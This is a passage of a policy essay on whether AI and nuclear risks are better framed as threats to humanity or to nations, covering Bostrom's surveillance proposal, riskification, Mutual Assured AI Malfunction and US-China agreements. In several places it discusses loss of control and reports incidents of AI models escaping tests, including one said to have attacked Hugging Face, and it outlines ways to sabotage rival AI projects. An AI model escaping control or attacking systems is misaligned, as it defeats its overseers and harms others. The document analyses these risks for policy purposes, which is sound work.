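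For AI, the exponent in the risk formula would be the number of new generations of systems instead of the number of years. If each generation carried a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, ten would together carry a risk of about 18 per cent. Ten generations of AI might take only a few years, so today's leaders could expect most of the danger to fall within their own lifetimes. Rendall's argument about passing harm on to later generations of people is therefore weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, though the temptation to take one more step remains.

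The Collingridge dilemma may apply more directly. Companies and governments are building AI into critical services while people still disagree about how dangerous it is, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* warns that the harm may become apparent only after it is serious. Unlike nuclear war, AI can fail in small ways first. Incidents such as the escape that made OpenAI halt work on its strongest models could keep officials alert, but they could also make them complacent. NASA's managers grew more relaxed about small flaws in the space shuttle as flights kept returning safely, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986.

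## Is framing a threat as one to humanity necessary or desirable?

Scholars who explain why appeals on behalf of humanity fail, whether they blame rivalry, cost or complacency, mostly assume that the world would be safer if the appeals succeeded. This is the unstated premise 6 of the rivalry thesis, that framing threats as threats to all humanity is the way to safety. Some critics argue that the framing itself does harm. Others think governments can take most of the useful measures without it.

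### Speaking for everyone

In their response to Sears's 2020 article, Hobson and Corry argue that framing a threat as one to humanity can do harm. People differ enormously in how much danger they create and how much they would suffer from it, and treating them all as one endangered species can obscure both differences. Talk of humanity also has an ugly history, because people who claimed to act for civilisation often classed others as savages, closer to nature than to mankind. Hobson and Corry fear that a powerful group could again pass off its own interests as everyone's.

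In February 1946 Ben Wyatt, the American naval officer governing the Marshall Islands, asked the 167 people of Bikini atoll to leave so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. He told them the tests were for the good of mankind. By 1958 the United States had exploded 23 nuclear devices at Bikini, and fallout from a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 had sickened people on Rongelap, another atoll. The Bikini islanders' descendants still live elsewhere.

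Sears could answer that the tests were part of a national weapons programme that was only presented as serving mankind, and that a government which really put humanity first would have cancelled them. That is fair, but the islanders had no way to check whether Wyatt was sincere. The states most able to act for humanity also have more interests of their own to protect than other states do.

Hobson and Corry also doubt that security thinking can be extended from the nation to the species without carrying over national habits. Sears held that the logic of security stays the same whatever needs protecting. Hobson and Corry reply that this logic developed in particular institutions, above all the national security bodies that governments built from about 1940, and that it tends to divide people into "us" and "them". *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) lists the other dangers that critics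 usually cite, including secrecy, suspended rights, state violence and a stronger executive. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, likewise want scholars of existential risk to account for the dangers of exceptional action to prevent a catastrophe.

### Watching everyone to stop a few

Hobson and Corry's main example of where this thinking can lead is the proposal for worldwide surveillance in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

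If an invention let individuals destroy cities, and one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 plotters. A police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom concludes that only extremely reliable preventive policing could protect civilisation from such an invention.

In Bostrom's example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. AI software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. At $140 per person, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. Bostrom also thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000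 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

The objection about emergency powers applies fully here. The system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so governments would have to install it before they knew they needed it. Bostrom himself calls the result "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could immediately use it for oppression.

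The objection about powerful interests also applies here. Bostrom writes that one superpower strong enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would suffice for this danger. A country that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community".

Hobson and Corry are less fair when they treat Bostrom's paper as an uncritical embrace of security. Bostrom says the danger is one reason to favour surveillance, but he does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines that produce it. He also proposes requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use a surveillance system. Cremer and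 Kemp would go further and make the field's policy recommendations more democratic.

The extreme measures in Bostrom's example follow mainly from the imagined technology, which is cheap and needs only one user. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also speak for humanity, but they want governments to dismantle warheads, which doesn't require a camera on every citizen. Domestic surveillance would also do little to reduce rivalry between states, and Bostrom thinks it could make that rivalry worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with tight control over their populations. So the example shows that framing a threat as one to humanity can justify terrible measures, but not that it usually does.

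### The victims of national security

A fair comparison also has to include the harm governments have done in the name of the nation, without appealing to humanity. In 1942 the American government began confining about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. After September 2001 it secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans.

Sears warned that framing a shared danger in national terms could make it worse, and nuclear deterrence is the clearest example. Lewis-Jones cites a war game about a conflict over Taiwan in which three of the fifteen rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange. Each of those exchanges caused hundreds of millions of casualties, many of them presumably people who would have had no say in the dispute.

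Sears also has an answer on inequality. The abstracts in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* mention the "differential responsibility" of the great powers. A person can therefore say that a danger threatens everyone and still hold a few governments mostly responsible for it. But this doesn't settle who should bear the burden of protection, which was the islanders' problem at Bikini.

Sears's most basic reply is that people everywhere share an interest in survival. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, denies that survival is a neutral goal. Nuclear-armed states say they need their weapons to survive, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. States can therefore appeal to survival to justify preparing to kill everyone. Sears would presumably reply that the court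 was discussing the survival of a state, and that he wanted to put the survival of humanity first. He would be right about the court, but Considine still shows that agreeing on survival as a goal settles very little, because supporters of deterrence and of disarmament both claim it.

### When is an emergency justified?

A blanket objection to security language is hard to defend. In *The morality of security*, a symposium by Floyd, Loader and colleagues (2022), the criminologist Ian Loader observes that scholars tend to assume a securitization is overblown without showing that it is. The political scientist Rita Floyd instead offers conditions for justified securitization, adapted largely from the ethics of war. The threat must be real, what it threatens must deserve protection, and those raising the alarm must sincerely intend to protect it. The expected good must exceed the expected harm,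 and securitization must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Wyatt's appeal at Bikini probably fails the sincerity criterion. Permanent surveillance of everyone fails the harm criterion unless someone has shown that a technology like the imagined bomb exists or is very likely.

The condition about success is a problem for Sears's followers. If rivalry usually defeats humanity securitization, as premise 4 claims, then such securitization has a poor chance of success whenever rivals are hostile, and Floyd's theory would permit it only if the alternatives were even worse. So the more strongly someone believes premise 4, the less reason they have to rely on premise 6. Sears's own conditional reading avoids this problem because it allows that campaigners might first change what leaders believe or who influences them.

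### Threats, risks and ordinary problems

One alternative is desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary debate. E-International Relations recommends it for climate change, arguing that security framing made the subject a matter for states and their national interests. Much of the progress on climate has come through ordinary policy. German subsidies and Chinese factories helped cut the price of solar power by more than 80 per cent in the 2010s, and people could buy the panels without believing that civilisation was in danger. But German politicians might never have paid the subsidies without earlier warnings about the climate, so those warnings may have helped even where they led to no emergency measures.

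A middle course is to treat an issue as a lasting risk to be managed rather than a threat to be defeated. Corry (2012) coined the term riskification for this in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an approaching army, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, and people respond to it with long-term precautions.

*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) compares the three approaches, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells) adapts the comparison for AI. The first three rows below follow the adapted version. The last row applies it to the town that finds bacteria in its water.

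| | Threat-based securitization | Riskification | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers present the issue | Direct danger to something's survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that governments can measure and adjust |
| Aim | Defence against the threat | Better governance and resilience | The most benefit, through trade-offs |
| What it justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise with other goals |
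| The town's water | Shut off the supply tonight | Test every week and dig a backup well | Weigh new pipes against road repairs |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle column "risk-based securitization", while Corry insists that riskification is separate from securitization. The disagreement matters because a precaution can be as intrusive as an emergency measure. Bostrom's surveillance system belongs largely in the middle column, since it would be permanent and would watch for merely possible harm. Hobson and Corry worry about such cases, in which people respond to distant possibilities as urgently as they would to an attack. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that risk management can make insecurity feel permanent and lead people to police themselves.

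### Which AI measures need an emergency?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still prefer managing AI as a risk and, in the long run, as a matter of ordinary politics. They suggest that ordinary politics might be enough to make developers report how they train and test their most capable models, because drug and aircraft makers already face similar rules. But they think having a government or international agency register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

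The table sorts four measures in the same way. The entries are judgments, and a measure's mode can change if its scope or cost does.

| Measure | Comparable practice | Mode it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Aviation safety reports | Ordinary politics |
| Tests before release | Drug trials | Ordinary politics for familiar harms, riskification for catastrophic ones |
| Licensing the most capable systems | Nuclear power station licences | Riskification within one country, threat-based securitization for a worldwide scheme |
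| Moratorium on more capable systems | The 1974 pause in some genetic research | Riskification if narrow and brief, threat-based securitization if general and lasting |

Incident reporting is the easiest case. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes since 1976, and airlines accept the program because it puts little burden on them and helps prevent crashes.

Catastrophic dangers are harder to test for before release. Researchers can count how many patients recover in a drug trial, but nobody can run a trial to see how often an AI system escapes human control worldwide. Regulators therefore have to rely on riskification, testing for warning signs and leaving a margin for error.

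President Biden's 2023 order, which created the reporting rule that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells discuss, is a less clear example than they suggest because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule can be suitable for ordinary politics and still depend on security powers because Congress hasn't enacted it.

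Even a halt doesn't always require an emergency. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and a conference at Asilomar in California the next February replaced the pause with graded safety rules. But the pause lasted months and affected few laboratories, with little money at stake. A general halt to more capable AI would restrain some of the world's richest companies and could make a country lose a military lead.

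### The limits of ordinary politics

Defenders of humanity framing can reply that in ordinary politics, governments often act only after a disaster. Until 1938, American law let drug makers sell a product without first showing that it was safe. The law changed after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. Regulators couldn't learn from human extinction in this way, because nobody would be left.

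Ordinary politics can justify very expensive measures in principle. American regulators typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At that figure, a measure that cut the chance of all 340 million Americans dying by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $3.4 trillion to the United States alone. A halt could therefore pass a normal cost-benefit test without anyone describing the threat as one to humanity. But officials would have to agree on how much the halt would reduce the risk, and experts on AI disagree by far more than a tenth of a percentage point, while the companies that would lose money know roughly how much they would lose.

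Threat-based securitization has this problem too. Bostrom expects strong public support for drastic measures after visible disasters, but says the will to take them may never appear when the evidence is open to dispute. Riskification may therefore work better in the early stages of an uncertain danger, because officials can justify a precaution without proving that an attack or accident is imminent.

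Floyd's theory has a related difficulty. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, she holds that securitization becomes a duty only after less harmful measures have been tried once and have failed. If a danger could kill everyone, that one failure might leave nobody to carry out the duty. She permits governments to act earlier if doing so has the best chance of success, but she does not require it. Floyd (2024), in *Systemic Actors and the Obligation to Securitize*, assigns the duty to the UN Security Council when states and regional bodies fail. The United States, Russia and China all have vetoes there, so the duty would fall on the rivals whose disagreement Sears was trying to explain.

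Risk management also has a limit when a danger never goes away. If it halved a yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent, the chance of a war within a century would fall from 39 to 22 per cent. That would be a great achievement, but people would still be living with the weapons, as Uchaev and Kvartalnov say governments have learned to do. Eliminating the risk would require the nuclear powers to disarm together, and no regulator can order them to.

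Framing a threat as one to humanity matters least for reporting, testing and most national licensing, where governments already have laws and practices to copy. Those measures can also make a later halt more practical, because officials would know which companies to inspect and what to look for. The framing matters most for a lasting worldwide halt, since every great power would have to give up an advantage at the same time. Even then, a government might agree because it feared for its own citizens, in which case the halt would depend on national security concerns.

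## The case that national security can address catastrophic AI risk

A government that fears for its own citizens may protect everyone else without meaning to. Supporters of this view accept Sears's claim that great powers put themselves first, but deny that this must lead to disaster. They reject premise 3, that the national and humanity framings call for incompatible measures, and premise 5, that the danger remains when the national framing wins.

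Their argument has four steps.

1. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also destroy the state, so every government has a selfish reason to prevent one.
2. Security agencies have the money, secrecy and legal authority to act quickly.
3. Some of the measures a state takes for itself also protect other states.
4. Once several states have acted alone, they may agree to deal together with whatever none of them can handle alone.

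Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give a detailed version of the case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to treat superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, much as they have treated nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They think AI threatens a nation through rival states, terrorists and systems that nobody controls.

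Extinction would be bad for the state, but this selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe has to compete with others, including fear of a rival. The claim about money and authority is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which would be more than $100 billion today, and civilian regulators don't get budgets that large. Security agencies can also investigate smuggling, spy on foreign projects and keep a discovery secret if publishing it would help an attacker.

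### When one state's protection protects others

The third step depends on what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, adapting an idea from Buzan and Wæver, call positive linkage. Linkage is positive when measures one state takes for its own security also make other states safer, just as a town that vaccinates its residents against measles protects its neighbours by leaving the disease fewer people to spread through. It is negative when the measures make other states less safe, as when a town raises its flood wall and may send the water into the next town.

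Suppose the American government decides that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. It might make American developers limit what their models can do in biology, or make companies that sell DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. The aim would be to protect Americans, but people elsewhere would be safer too, because epidemics spread across borders. The benefit to other countries is largest when one country's companies supply the world, because a safeguard inside a model works wherever people use the model. The benefit is smaller if anyone can download a comparable model from a country without the rule.

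Linkage can be positive even when the motive is hostile. A government might guard its companies' AI models only to keep a rival from copying them, and so also keep them from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on whose survival a government invokes than on how it describes and responds to the threat. If they are right, premise 3 is too general, because a government's measures can't be inferred from the referent object alone.

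They also call national securitization a potential "stepping stone" to macrosecuritization. A government can put its own agencies to work sooner than it can organise talks among rivals, and it can justify the effort to its public more easily. Governments that each fear losing their monopoly on force, to terrorists or to AI itself, may then find that they want the same thing. They cite biological weapons, which they say countries decided to give up before agreeing to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States did so, but the Soviet Union did not.

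Acting alone can also make a treaty less attractive. Suppose pathogens designed with AI threaten a state with an expected loss of 10. A treaty would remove 8 of that loss and cost 3 to negotiate and enforce, so the state wants it. If national safeguards have already removed 6 of that 8, the treaty removes only 2 more and is no longer worth its cost. But national rules can also lower that cost. Companies that obey strict rules at home have a reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors, as DuPont did with CFCs. If their support cuts the cost of the treaty from 3 to 1, the treaty is worth having again. The stepping-stone claim is therefore most plausible where national measures leave much of the danger in place and give companies a reason to support international rules.

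### Four threats

The case for national security is much stronger for some dangers than for others. The entries in this table are judgments about two rivals that are both developing advanced AI.

| Threat | Do rivals fear the same thing? | Typical national measure | Effect on other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists | Yes | Safeguards in models, screening of DNA orders | Mostly safer |
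| Theft of models | Partly, since each fears theft by the other | Better security at AI companies | Safer from terrorists, but further behind the leader |
| Loss of control | Yes, but each also fears falling behind | Testing, monitoring and delay | Safer, if the state accepts the delay |
| A rival's dominance | No, since each is the other's threat | Faster development, plans for sabotage | Usually less safe |

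The case is easiest to make for terrorism. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group could do far worse if AI guided it through designing a pathogen, finding materials and spreading the disease. Defenders would struggle to keep up because a virus can multiply faster than researchers can develop a treatment. Such an attack would harm both the United States and China, so both would gain if governments could track the most advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from selling them to terrorists.

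Even here, the two governments' interests don't match perfectly. A government can deny terrorists the means to design a pathogen and still want those means for itself, as the secret Soviet weapons programme showed. A country whose AI companies are behind may also want them to publish their models, since free models attract users. Once a company has published a model, it can't take the model back or stop people from removing the safeguards.

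Preventing the theft of AI models can help one country compete while also protecting people in rival countries. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. If the American government made companies guard their weights against Chinese spies, China would fall further behind, but people in China would also be safer from terrorists who might otherwise have stolen the weights.

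Better security might also give the leading country more time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months on making superintelligence safe, and that a lead of one or two months would leave no such margin. But the lead makes people safer only if the leader slows down. It may also be hard to keep. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The figures come from users' ratings of chatbots, so they are a poor guide to any military lead. Still, a rival that can't steal the weights can read published research or work out the same methods.

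Loss of control is a harder case for those who defend the national security approach, because the danger comes partly from the state's own AI programme. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does research at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think people who let this process run at full speed would probably lose control of it. A government that understood this would have a strong selfish reason to go slowly.

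But they concede that fear of a rival could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed a similar preference. Suppose a leader counts human extinction as a loss of 100 and a rival's dominance as a loss of 50. If the leader's country holds back, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of dominating, for an expected loss of 30. If the country races and keeps control of its AI, that chance falls to 20 per cent, but if it loses control, humanity goes extinct. Racing then has the lower expected loss as long as the risk of losing control is below about 22 per cent. If the leader counts the rival's dominance as a loss of only 5, the limit falls to about 2 per cent.

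The leader in this example wants to avoid extinction just as much in both cases, and only the fear of the rival changes. This is the strongest point for the rivalry thesis. If two countries each accept a 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought a risk of igniting the atmosphere above three in a million would be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near Compton's limit, but don't expect them to do so without coordinating.

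Linkage is usually negative for the fourth threat, a rival's dominance. Each state tries to escape domination by getting ahead, which is what the other fears. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect such states to give AI a larger military role, spend more on the race and take less care. At the extreme, a country might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a permanent advantage. In 2024 an American commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build general AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose that idea because China could see the site by satellite and would respond before the project succeeded.

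### Making an enemy safer

States sometimes help a rival avoid accidents. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy it. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so better Soviet locks were in the American interest.

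In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when states share this kind of technology. He argues that it depends partly on how complex the technology is. An official can explain the idea of a coded lock in a speech, but helping another state fit one may require discussing how the warhead works, which neither side will do unless their experts already have a good working relationship. In the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did hold exchanges on nuclear security, but these ended after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs.

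The locks count against premise 3, because the United States adopted them for its own safety and they also protected its enemy and everyone else. They count less against premise 5, because they reduced only the risk of unauthorised use. Both countries kept building weapons, so the danger of a deliberate war remained.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent to AI. It warns that technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that the two countries might do better to discuss how they manage risk and report incidents. The problem is worse for AI than for warheads because some safety methods also make AI more useful, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. For example, researchers developed training on people's ratings of a model's answers partly to make AI safer, and it also helped turn language models into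 popular products.

Rivalry can end this kind of cooperation even when the shared enemy is a terrorist. In 2016 China and the United States jointly opened a centre outside Beijing to improve the protection of nuclear materials. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed the two countries' official work on nuclear security. Neither government wants terrorists to get a bomb, so this counts against the claim that a common danger will hold rivals together. Experts from both sides still meet, most recently at the centre in July 2026, which supports Ding's emphasis on contacts among experts, since these can continue when official ones stop.

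### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using states' fear of a rival's dominance to restrain all of them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that might escape its control, its rivals disable the project. Because every state expects this, none tries to build such an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading powers are already in roughly this position.

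A rival would start with spying and then move to secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the builder would find it very hard to defend against this. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it.

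They also suggest ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments would explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, put large data centres far from cities, and let rivals check that ordinary AI services weren't cover for something more dangerous. AI inspectors might one day read a company's code on site and report only whether the company was following the rules. This would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, that inspectors learn more than the inspected state can safely reveal.

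This scheme doesn't require anyone to put humanity first. If it worked, premise 5 would be false in the most important case, because states acting from fear of one another would delay superintelligence for everyone.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an attack, and a large nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a guess about what a training run will produce. Suppose a rival has 100 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance, and that spies recognise a real bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the harmless projects. On average they will suspect about six projects, about five of them harmless. If a government sabotaged all six, its rival would have good reason to think the aim was to cripple its AI industry.

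Futerman raised a related danger in 2024, before the MAIM proposal appeared. He argued that leaders might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if they thought a superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. But he also concluded that states that expect their rivals to stop them by force may see that nobody can win the race, and may agree not to race.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because they think nobody could verify it. But a state that relies on sabotage needs much the same information as one that relies on a treaty. Spies can gather it without permission, but the other side tries to mislead them. Threatening sabotage makes more sense as a way to reach an agreement than as a substitute for one. Its proponents don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and they expect the threat to give states a reason to open their data centres to inspection.

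### Secrecy and races that outlive their cause

Futerman's main objection is about what happens inside a government once security officials take charge. His essay is a reply to Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Futerman thinks emphasizing national security over humanity makes a race more likely, because leaders who believe survival depends on winning will race even against a competitor that isn't racing.

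He also expects decisions to be made in secret, where the people most worried about safety lose their influence. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and about 70 other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Because their work was secret, they sent the petition through official channels. General Groves's office held on to it, and Truman apparently never saw it.

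The Manhattan Project also outlived its original purpose. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that the German programme was nowhere near success, but the American one continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

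These cases are a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to gain a lead and then use it for safety. Officials would have to spend years treating second place as fatal and then voluntarily give up some of their lead. Security establishments sometimes change course, as the American one did on biological weapons, but the military had little use for those and would probably have many uses for superintelligence.

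Futerman agrees that governments should protect model weights, but he thinks they can do so through ordinary politics. In the discussion under his essay, he argued that national securitization had such a poor record that doubts about humanity framing were no reason to support it. One reader then asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor humanity framing was likely to succeed. That question matters to a campaigner when the only officials who will listen work in defence. The campaigner could consider whether ordinary politics would deliver each measure soon enough.

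Leicht's essay on American AI policy, *Locked Down*, argues that it is largely too late to choose whether states take control of AI. Leicht argues that states have usually taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. They have occasionally failed because the technology was too elusive, most clearly when they tried to restrict encryption. AI is easier to control because it depends on centralised infrastructure and government goodwill. Leicht also considers some of this control justified, citing an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

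But Leicht shares much of Futerman's worry about secrecy. Once an intelligence agency classifies the important facts about AI, it can claim that only its own staff know enough to make policy, and nobody outside can check. The government could then use advanced AI to watch other developers, which might entrench its control. Leicht proposes spreading power by keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a law soon so that the president doesn't act alone, protecting whistleblowers, and paying outside evaluators to become better at testing AI than the intelligence agencies are. Outside organisations helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Leicht thinks many people would have trusted an intelligence agency less.

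Governments can also choose which parts of AI to treat as a security matter. An essay posted on an online forum after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 argues that Americans worried that a Chinese company had made the model, when they should have worried that anyone could download it. On this view, governments should treat the unrestricted release of dangerous models, recklessly fast development and the use of AI in weapons as security problems, and leave the rest of AI alone.

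The distinction is sensible, but whichever agency is in charge of applying it will probably influence what the government sees as the threat, given the differences Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found between security bodies and the Biden White House. Leicht's proposals about civilian agencies are therefore more important to the argument than they might seem.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

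Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an arms race is lowering safety standards and making the United States less secure. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop ways to measure a technology's risk and set a limit that the public would accept. For nuclear power, he suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would expose each person to a risk a thousand times higher.

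Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure the risk and the public's representatives should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now do both. The companies promise that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what would count as one or how small a probability they are aiming for. By contrast, an engineer who certifies an emergency shutdown system at the strictest level has to show that it will fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The military also creates new weaknesses when it builds commercial AI models into its systems, because an enemy can tamper with the data or software behind them.

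Their objection applies to the second step of the case for national security. Security agencies that depend on companies to tell them what is safe may use their authority to approve dangerous systems quickly. Adding military secrecy to commercial secrecy would make mistakes harder to find.

The history that Khlaaf and Myers West tell also counts against Sears, because engineers and regulators set strict limits for nuclear power during an arms race, and rivalry didn't force them to lower their standards. American nuclear weapons had a worse record. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps towards exploding. A government weapons engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single switch had prevented a disaster. The contrast suggests that safety suffers most where the military wants a system ready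 for use at any moment. Khlaaf and Myers West would not welcome support from either side in the debate over Sears, since they regard the claim that AI threatens human existence as speculative.

Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, calls a similar bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". Politicians and companies promise that if the country drops safety rules, it will win the AI race and can deal with the risks afterwards. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI told the American government that state laws on AI could harm national security. Abiri replies that a lead won't last, that good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation makes a country less safe. The country would suffer more cyberattacks and propaganda in the near term, more people could later make biological weapons, and the country might eventually deploy AI that nobody could control.

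This shows how easily people can use national security as an argument against safety. It is weaker evidence that the national framing causes deregulation, because companies that dislike a rule can also say that it will eliminate jobs or slow innovation. Abiri argues that security requires stronger rules, and doesn't object to treating AI as a security problem. His position is therefore closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues than the title *Mutually Assured Deregulation* suggests. They all want governments to stop the means of making biological weapons from spreading, and expect a reckless race to end badly for the country that starts it.

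### What each side needs to be true

The national security case requires four things besides a shared danger. Leaders have to believe that losing control of AI, or letting terrorists use it, is at least comparable to falling behind a rival. Otherwise they will accept the kind of risk that made racing look attractive in the example above. The measures they choose have to work across borders. People outside the security agencies have to see enough of the evidence to notice when those measures fail. And a country with a lead has to be willing to give up some of that lead to reduce the risk.

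The critics need to show that naming a rival changes what governments do, not just what they say. If a government drops safety tests because a competitor is catching up, or keeps racing after learning that the competitor has stopped, that supports Futerman and Sears. If fear of a rival or a terrorist leads it to protect model weights and screen DNA orders after ordinary politics had failed to bring about those measures, then the national framing has made people safer. Futerman could still object that the framing did more harm than good by making a race or a war more likely, and a few successful safeguards wouldn't prove him wrong.

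The hardest test would come if a government learned that its country's best AI model was unsafe while a rival's was only a few months behind, because national security would then give the government reasons both to stop and to continue.

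## What the United States and China have done about AI risk

Neither the United States nor China has publicly faced a choice that stark, but both have made many smaller decisions about AI. Those decisions can be used to test the rivalry thesis against the national security view, provided that each view's predictions are stated before the decisions are examined. Otherwise, a supporter of either view can explain almost any decision after the fact.

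### Two sets of predictions

| Evidence | Rivalry thesis | National security view |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements between the two states | Vague, and easy to drop when relations worsen | Narrow but specific, on dangers both states fear |
| Measures at home | Mostly meant to gain or keep a lead | Enforceable safeguards against terrorists, hackers and unsafe systems |
| Conflicts between safety and speed | Speed wins | Safety wins at least sometimes |
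| People who ask for restraint | Lose influence | Keep enough influence to change some decisions |

The predictions overlap, because most diplomacy starts with vague words even when it later succeeds. Suppose a vague agreement is 90 per cent likely if the rivalry thesis is right and 60 per cent likely if the national security view is right. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should, after seeing a vague agreement, give the rivalry thesis a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the two states had instead signed a binding agreement, which is 10 per cent likely under the rivalry thesis and 40 per cent likely under the other view, that chance should have fallen to 20 per cent. A vague agreement is therefore weaker evidence for Sears's thesis than a binding one would be against it.

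It is also early. Seventeen years passed between Baruch's speech on atomic energy and the first hotline between Washington and Moscow.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The danger was that an AI system might misread a warning and start a nuclear war.

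The timing is good evidence for Sears's critics. China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, with that dispute unresolved, it agreed with the United States on a narrow statement about a danger both countries shared.

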